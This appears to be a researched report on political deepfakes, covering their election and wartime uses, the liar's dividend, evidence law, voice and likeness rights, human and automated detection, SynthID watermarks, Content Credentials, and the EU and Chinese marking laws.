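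By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI openly. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words he had really said in an interview with a reporter. By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI, on which sponsors had spent nearly $80 million. About seven in ten carried no disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). The count includes harmless uses of AI and stops two months before the vote. It is good evidence that the practice has become ordinary, but it does not show whether the adverts changed any result.

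In wartime, forgers can exploit moments when official news is scarce. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The head didn't fit the body. Ukraine's government had already warned of such a fake, and Zelensky responded with a genuine video almost immediately.

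A better forgery was more successful in May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan. Someone altered footage of an old press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the clip had drawn about 700,000 views on X and that several Indian news outlets had reported it as real. No one has shown that a government made it. Unlike the surrender video, it contained a plausible claim that many viewers wanted to believe.

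### Effects on belief and trust

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented scandal about a senator as a deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text were about as convincing. An earlier Dutch experiment by Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021), with 278 participants, found that a deepfake of a politician lowered opinions of the politician but not of the party. Both experiments measured reactions straight after a single viewing, so repeated fakes might have a larger effect, and people might share a video more readily than a paragraph.

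The evidence on trust is more worrying. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. About one in six believed it, while a third were unsure, and those left unsure reported less trust in news on social media. The researchers chose at random which video each person saw, but not who was left unsure, so the evidence that doubt reduced trust is weaker than the evidence on the videos' effects. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them no better at recognising fake political videos, but more likely to disbelieve real ones.

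### The liar's dividend

That finding supports a prediction by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because the denial becomes more plausible.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal involving a real politician. The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's supposed response. In one version, the politician said that fake news and deepfakes had made it impossible to know what was true. In another, the politician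 blamed opponents for spreading the story and urged supporters to rally. Comparison groups saw, for example, an apology or no response.

Both false denials raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and helped more than apologising or keeping quiet. They worked against written reports but had little effect against video, probably because viewers feel they have seen the event for themselves, while readers have only the reporter's word for it. The denials did not lower general trust in the media. But the team collected its data before realistic AI video was common, and a viewer in 2026 has much better reason to doubt a clip.

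President Trump tried such a denial over a minor incident in September 2025, after a video showed someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. He said the video was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI for it.

### Recordings in court

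American courts set a low bar for admitting a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, such as testimony from the person who filmed it or from someone who knows the voice. The jury then decides what to believe. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness whose face barely moved and whose gestures repeated. The judge concluded that it was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, by contrast, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recordings of Elon Musk praising the company's self-driving software were genuine, arguing that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge rejected this argument because it would let any celebrity disown public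 statements, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has been cautious. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to evidence that a party acknowledges was produced by AI. Public comment closed in February 2026. The committee held back a separate draft on suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in case the problem grew. Under that draft, an opponent would first need to present evidence that a recording was fake, and the party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. Requiring some evidence first is sensible, since otherwise any guilty defendant could demand an expensive investigation just by claiming that a recording was fake.

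### Company promises and election laws

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, promised to combat deceptive AI in that year's elections. They agreed to work on detecting such content, to respond to it and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord set no targets or penalties. A year later the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that the companies' reports were too uneven for outsiders to judge whether they had kept their promises. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. This fits other evidence that deceptive AI was limited that year, though the figure covers only what the fact-checkers caught.

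In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 American states with laws on election deepfakes. Of these, 28 require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they are labelled. The Kansas Press Association's article describes important limits in two state laws. Louisiana's new law on campaign adverts carries up to two years in prison, but it exempts adverts about candidates for federal office, so a deepfake of someone running for Congress needs no label. Maryland's law allows up to five years, but prosecutors must prove that the maker acted knowingly or recklessly, had an aim such as influencing a vote, and caused or intended harm to a voter.

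Disclosure may also be less effective than legislators hope. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, labels made people less likely to believe the claims attached to misleading AI images, but a plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on their willingness to share or otherwise engage with them.

The First Amendment is the larger obstacle, because it protects even false political speech in most circumstances. California passed a ban on election deepfakes in 2024 after Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, made a parody campaign advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice and Musk shared it. The law allowed parody if it carried a label in type as large as any other text in the video. Kohls sued, arguing that the label would have filled the whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025, reasoning that the state could answer false speech with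 true speech before resorting to a ban. The same judge threw out a companion law on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230. In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law on free-speech grounds. Laws confined to lies about when and how to vote should be easier to defend, since they restrict much less political argument.

### Rights in a voice and a face

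Another approach is to give people control over imitations of themselves, whatever the purpose. Actors first got much of this control by contract. In November 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, ended a 118-day strike with an agreement that covers digital replicas, its term for AI imitations of a performer's voice or likeness. Studios must obtain consent and pay before using one. The request for consent must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, so a performer can't sign away all future uses in one clause. The contract binds only the studios that signed it.

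Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI in May 2024 shows how hard it can be to define a person's right to their own voice. Johansson had refused to voice ChatGPT, then heard that one of its voices, Sky, sounded so much like her that friends could not tell the difference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted the word "her", the title of a film in which she voices an AI. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another actor, hired before it approached Johansson. If so, OpenAI had not cloned anyone's voice without permission, but Johansson could still have had a claim, because American courts have sometimes sided with singers against advertisers who hired soundalikes. Giving famous people a strong right to their voices can limit how less famous people with similar voices earn a living.

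Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names and likenesses. It covers simulations as well as actual recordings, and makes people liable for supplying tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. The NO FAKES Act, which is not yet law, would give everyone a federal right over their voice and likeness, lasting up to 70 years after death. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), senators reintroduced it in May 2026, in its fourth version since 2023. Liability would range from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that don't comply. The Senate Judiciary Committee seems to have approved it on 18 June. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* describes a bill of this kind that cleared the committee, although a few senators wanted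 its free-speech problems fixed before a full vote.

Denmark has chosen copyright law for the same purpose. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) notes a debate over whether that is the right framework and whether Europe needs new rights at all. An earlier draft, summarised in *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025), was meant to take effect in March 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It would ban sharing realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and press platforms to remove them quickly.

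Satire, parody and political criticism would remain legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Justitia, a Danish think tank, had objected to that limit in the earlier draft, and the Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question, concerned its complaint that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Stampe, who has seen a photograph of herself turned into a video of her saying things she never said, admits that it will be hard to decide what crosses the limit and would leave that to the courts.

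## Detecting fakes and marking AI-generated media

People are not good at recognising fakes without help. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Guessing gives 50% when half of the items are fake.

### What people can see and hear

For *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 American students 200 faces each, half of them generated. The students were right 49% of the time and judged 69% of the generated faces to be real. The generator, StyleGAN2, dates from 2020, but the researchers had removed pictures with visible flaws.

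Newer generators are not always more convincing. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 adults on images from five generators. Before any training, participants judged 56.5–58% of single images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, 75–82% when they came from GPT-5, and 88–89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose faces often look too polished. But in an experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of ChatGPT's invented faces as synthetic, and 62% of the real photos as real. The prompts and the choice of pictures may therefore matter as much as the model.

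A few minutes of instruction can help people spot AI-generated images if it covers the generator that made them. In Guo and colleagues' study, a short video and five practice questions about the typical flaws in GPT-5's images raised accuracy on those images from 82% to 94%. General instruction lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images from 88% to 81%. The 342 participants who returned five months later had not become significantly worse.

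In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, silent five-second video clips of people speaking. The students spotted 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video models. This was better than guessing, because they called only 24% of the genuine clips fake, and someone who couldn't tell the two apart would flag both equally often. But they couldn't tell genuine clips from those made by one model, LTX 2.3, when it animated the first frame of a real video. They flagged 25.2% of those clips, about the same share as of genuine ones. Older fakes were easier to spot, and people in the study caught 74.5% of those from a collection of face swaps and animated faces.

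Results for voices are similar. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that AI was involved. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. This second test is closer to a fraudulent family call, where the victim is wondering who is speaking rather than whether the voice is real.

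Müller and Choong collected judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64.1% of real speech, down from 72.7%. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything they hear, which would increase the liar's dividend. But the two versions used real recordings from different collections, so harder clips may explain some of the fall.

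### How detectors learn and why they fail

A detector is a classifier that estimates whether a piece of media is AI-generated or altered. Its developers collect genuine and fake examples and adjust a neural network to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine item, and p is the network's estimate of the probability that the item is fake. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the network gives a genuine photo a p of 0.99, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a p of 0.6. After training, the developers set a threshold, often 0.5, above which the detector calls an item fake.

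A detector trained this way can learn any feature that separates the two sets of examples, even one that has little to do with fakery in general. If it is trained on face swaps, it may learn to find the seam around an inserted face, which a fully generated video doesn't have. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested one detector that classified 97% of still faces correctly. The better of their two video detectors, which they tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on, classified 49% of videos correctly and labelled 86% of the genuine ones as fake.

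Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a more recent collection of similar fakes, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26's newer videos.

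Retraining on new data can fix much of this, but a developer can't know in advance which generator's clips will most help a detector recognize videos from the next generator. The researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-weight model, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on videos from Grok, Google's Veo and Alibaba's Wan 2.6, three commercial systems that weren't in its training data. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average score.

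Compression also makes fakes harder to detect because it discards fine detail that may contain the evidence. Platforms usually compress or shrink uploaded files, so a video that has passed through several apps has lost detail several times. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind. Its AUC on images fell from 0.936 for the originals to 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after downscaling. Compression can also cause false alarms, because a detector trained on few degraded genuine photos may treat the damage as a sign of AI.

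The usual way of choosing which version of a detector to release can pick a worse one. Training produces a series of versions, and developers normally keep the one that does best on a set of images reserved for the purpose. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the version chosen this way had 98.4% accuracy on the reserved images but 88.9% on 10,905 others, where it labelled 21.1% of the genuine photographs as fake. A version made by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training ranked last in the selection but had 94.8% accuracy on the same 10,905 images.

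### Benchmarks and commercial products

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that had circulated on social media, was early evidence that laboratory scores overstated what detectors could do. According to Miyachi and Uys, open-source detectors lost 45–50% of their AUC on it, enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to about chance. Commercial tools did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

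One possible reason is that the laboratory tests were too easy. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, checked this with networks that other researchers had trained to represent ordinary images, video or speech as lists of numbers, not to spot fakes. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the numbers. On a large video benchmark, the classifier's AUC was 0.885, against 0.898 for the best purpose-built detector. On an image benchmark, it scored 0.797 against 0.830. Detectors can therefore achieve much of their performance on these benchmarks without specialised forensic methods.

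The averages also obscure differences between generators. The simple video classifier's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 and was highest for generators whose output resembled the fakes in its training data. A benchmark with many generators similar to those in the training data is a poor test of how a detector will perform on a new one.

Buyers of commercial detectors have few independent tests to consult. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five products on the same 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. The products caught between 25% and 99% of the fakes and correctly identified between 86% and 100% of the genuine images. Neural Defend caught the most fakes but wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images. Sightengine, Hive and TruthScan flagged no genuine images, but each missed at least 64% of the fakes.

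Part of this difference comes from the threshold. Hive and TruthScan ranked the images well, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92, but most fakes scored below the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers applied to every product. A customer could catch more fakes by lowering the threshold. It is hard to tell from 21 genuine images how many false alarms this would cause, since a product that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

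### When genuine uploads far outnumber fakes

False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads to a platform are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine uploads. It catches 90 fakes but also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 99,900 genuine uploads. Fewer than 1% of the 10,080 items it flags are fake.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more fakes. When Miyachi and Uys set their detector to flag only 1% of genuine items, it caught 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. In the example, it would catch 24 fakes and flag 999 genuine uploads. Removing uploads automatically on this basis would be indefensible, though a flag might still justify human review.

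The same detector is much more useful to a journalist who already doubts a clip. If half of the clips journalists send it are fake, 90% of its flags will be correct. Its advertised accuracy is the same in both cases, so a buyer also needs to know how common fakes are in the material the detector will check.

### Watermarks

A company can mark its AI output on purpose instead of relying on traces that the generator leaves by accident. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read. Google's SynthID is the most widely documented system. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a version that works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. An encoder network changes the pixels slightly to embed a message in bits, and a decoder network tries to recover it. Developers generally train such networks together, penalising visible changes and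 misread bits. During training, they also distort the picture before it reaches the decoder, so that the networks learn a signal that can survive ordinary editing.

The decoder rarely recovers every bit after an image has been edited, so the company has to decide how many must match. Take a 48-bit mark. In an unmarked picture each bit matches by chance half the time, like a coin toss, and the probability of at least 40 matches is

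[C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about 1.7 in a million. C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. Requiring 44 matches reduces this to less than one in a billion, but makes the mark more fragile. If editing flips each bit with a probability of 10%, the reader still recognises about 95% of marked pictures with the 40-bit rule, but only 47% with the 44-bit rule.

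SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated media, began in August 2023 as a test for some of the company's cloud customers, according to PPC Land. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. In October, Google put the number of marked images and videos at 180 billion, including output from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The marks can also show which part of a file came from AI. For example, Google's checking tool can find a mark in a ten-second section of a video's soundtrack and none in its pictures.

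On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website for these checks, announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The site covers four companies' tools and doesn't allow bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A positive result is strong evidence that one of these tools made or altered the file, but a negative result is weak evidence because the file may come from another company's model or may have lost its mark.

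Watermarks generally survive cropping, compression and colour changes better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage. *UnMarker* (2025), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, describes an attack that left no tested scheme with a detection rate above 43%. It also reports removing 79% of SynthID marks, which Google disputes.

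### Content Credentials

Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made and edited, attached to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and is known publicly as Content Credentials. When a camera or program saves a file, it lists facts such as the device, the time, the edits and any use of AI. It adds a hash, which is a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents are altered. It then signs the whole record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the key's owner. The signer is usually a company, such as a camera maker, Adobe or OpenAI, rather than the person who took or edited the picture.

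A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed the record and that nobody has changed the protected contents since, but not that the record is true. A signed photo can show a staged scene or carry a false caption, and the signer's own system may be faulty. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

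The record is also easy to lose. Many platforms drop it when they convert an upload to their own format, and a screenshot doesn't include it. The resulting file is unsigned and could equally be a fake or a genuine photo from an older phone. A company can partly solve this by keeping a copy of the record and marking the picture with a watermark that points to it, but this only works if someone checks for the watermark.

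Platforms often fail to use the information they have. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, and only in the video's description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported an audit of 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms had correctly labelled about 30%. Pinterest did best with 55%, while Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own tools. These results predate the European marking rules, so the rate may since have improved. From January 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing provenance records such as Content Credentials, where keeping them is technically feasible.

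### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can identify them as AI output. The marks must be as effective, robust and interoperable as technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

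Deployers must tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial. If it is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in a film's credits. Since deployers are professional users, a private individual who posts a deepfake may have no duty under Article 50 to disclose it.

These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). That is less than half the maximum for breaking the Article 5 ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from June 2026. Under its drafts, providers would combine signed metadata with a watermark.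 Using both is sensible because a platform may remove the metadata when it converts a file but leave the watermark intact.

China regulated earlier and gave platforms more duties. Its deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, require providers to embed hidden marks in AI output and add visible labels where the public might be misled. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. Under more detailed labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, AI output that could mislead the public generally needs a visible or audible notice, and its metadata must identify it as synthetic and name the provider. Providers can supply a file without the visible notice if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but they must keep a record of this for at least six months.

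Chinese platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If they don't, but the user has declared the item AI-generated, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they find no label or declaration but detect other traces of AI, they mark the item as suspected. This last duty covers files that Article 50 would miss, but it relies on detectors, and the base-rate problem means that many genuine uploads may get the "suspected" label. In the EU, very large platforms have a looser duty under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce the risks they create.

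### Honest users and unmarked tools

The main objection to marking is that honest users will comply while abusers will choose tools that leave no mark. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that watermarks and Content Credentials depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against generators that don't take part. Laws can force large companies to take part. Article 50 also covers developers of open-weight models, but it is harder to enforce for these models because anyone who runs one on their own computer can often switch the marking off. Operators of nudify tools who already hide from regulators have little reason to add marks.

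Marking can still be worthwhile if enough abuse comes from mainstream services, as it did in some of the best-known cases. Grok generated its sexualised images on xAI's servers. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire calls used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month, according to Barrington and colleagues. Many abusers use whatever is cheap and convenient, and removing a mark takes some knowledge and effort.

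In the base-rate example, suppose that half of the 100 fakes come from services that use the 48-bit mark, and that 90% of those marks survive. A check for 40 matching bits would find 45 fakes and, on average, wrongly flag fewer than one of the 99,900 genuine uploads. The detector with 90% accuracy would find twice as many fakes but wrongly flag 9,990 genuine uploads. A platform could therefore label marked files automatically and use detectors only for files that someone has already reported.

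This argument depends on people not treating unmarked files as genuine. As marks become more common, people will be more tempted to do so, which would help forgers who use tools that don't add marks. A mark also doesn't show whether a file is a fraudulent video or a harmless cartoon made with the same model, so someone still has to judge how the file is being used.
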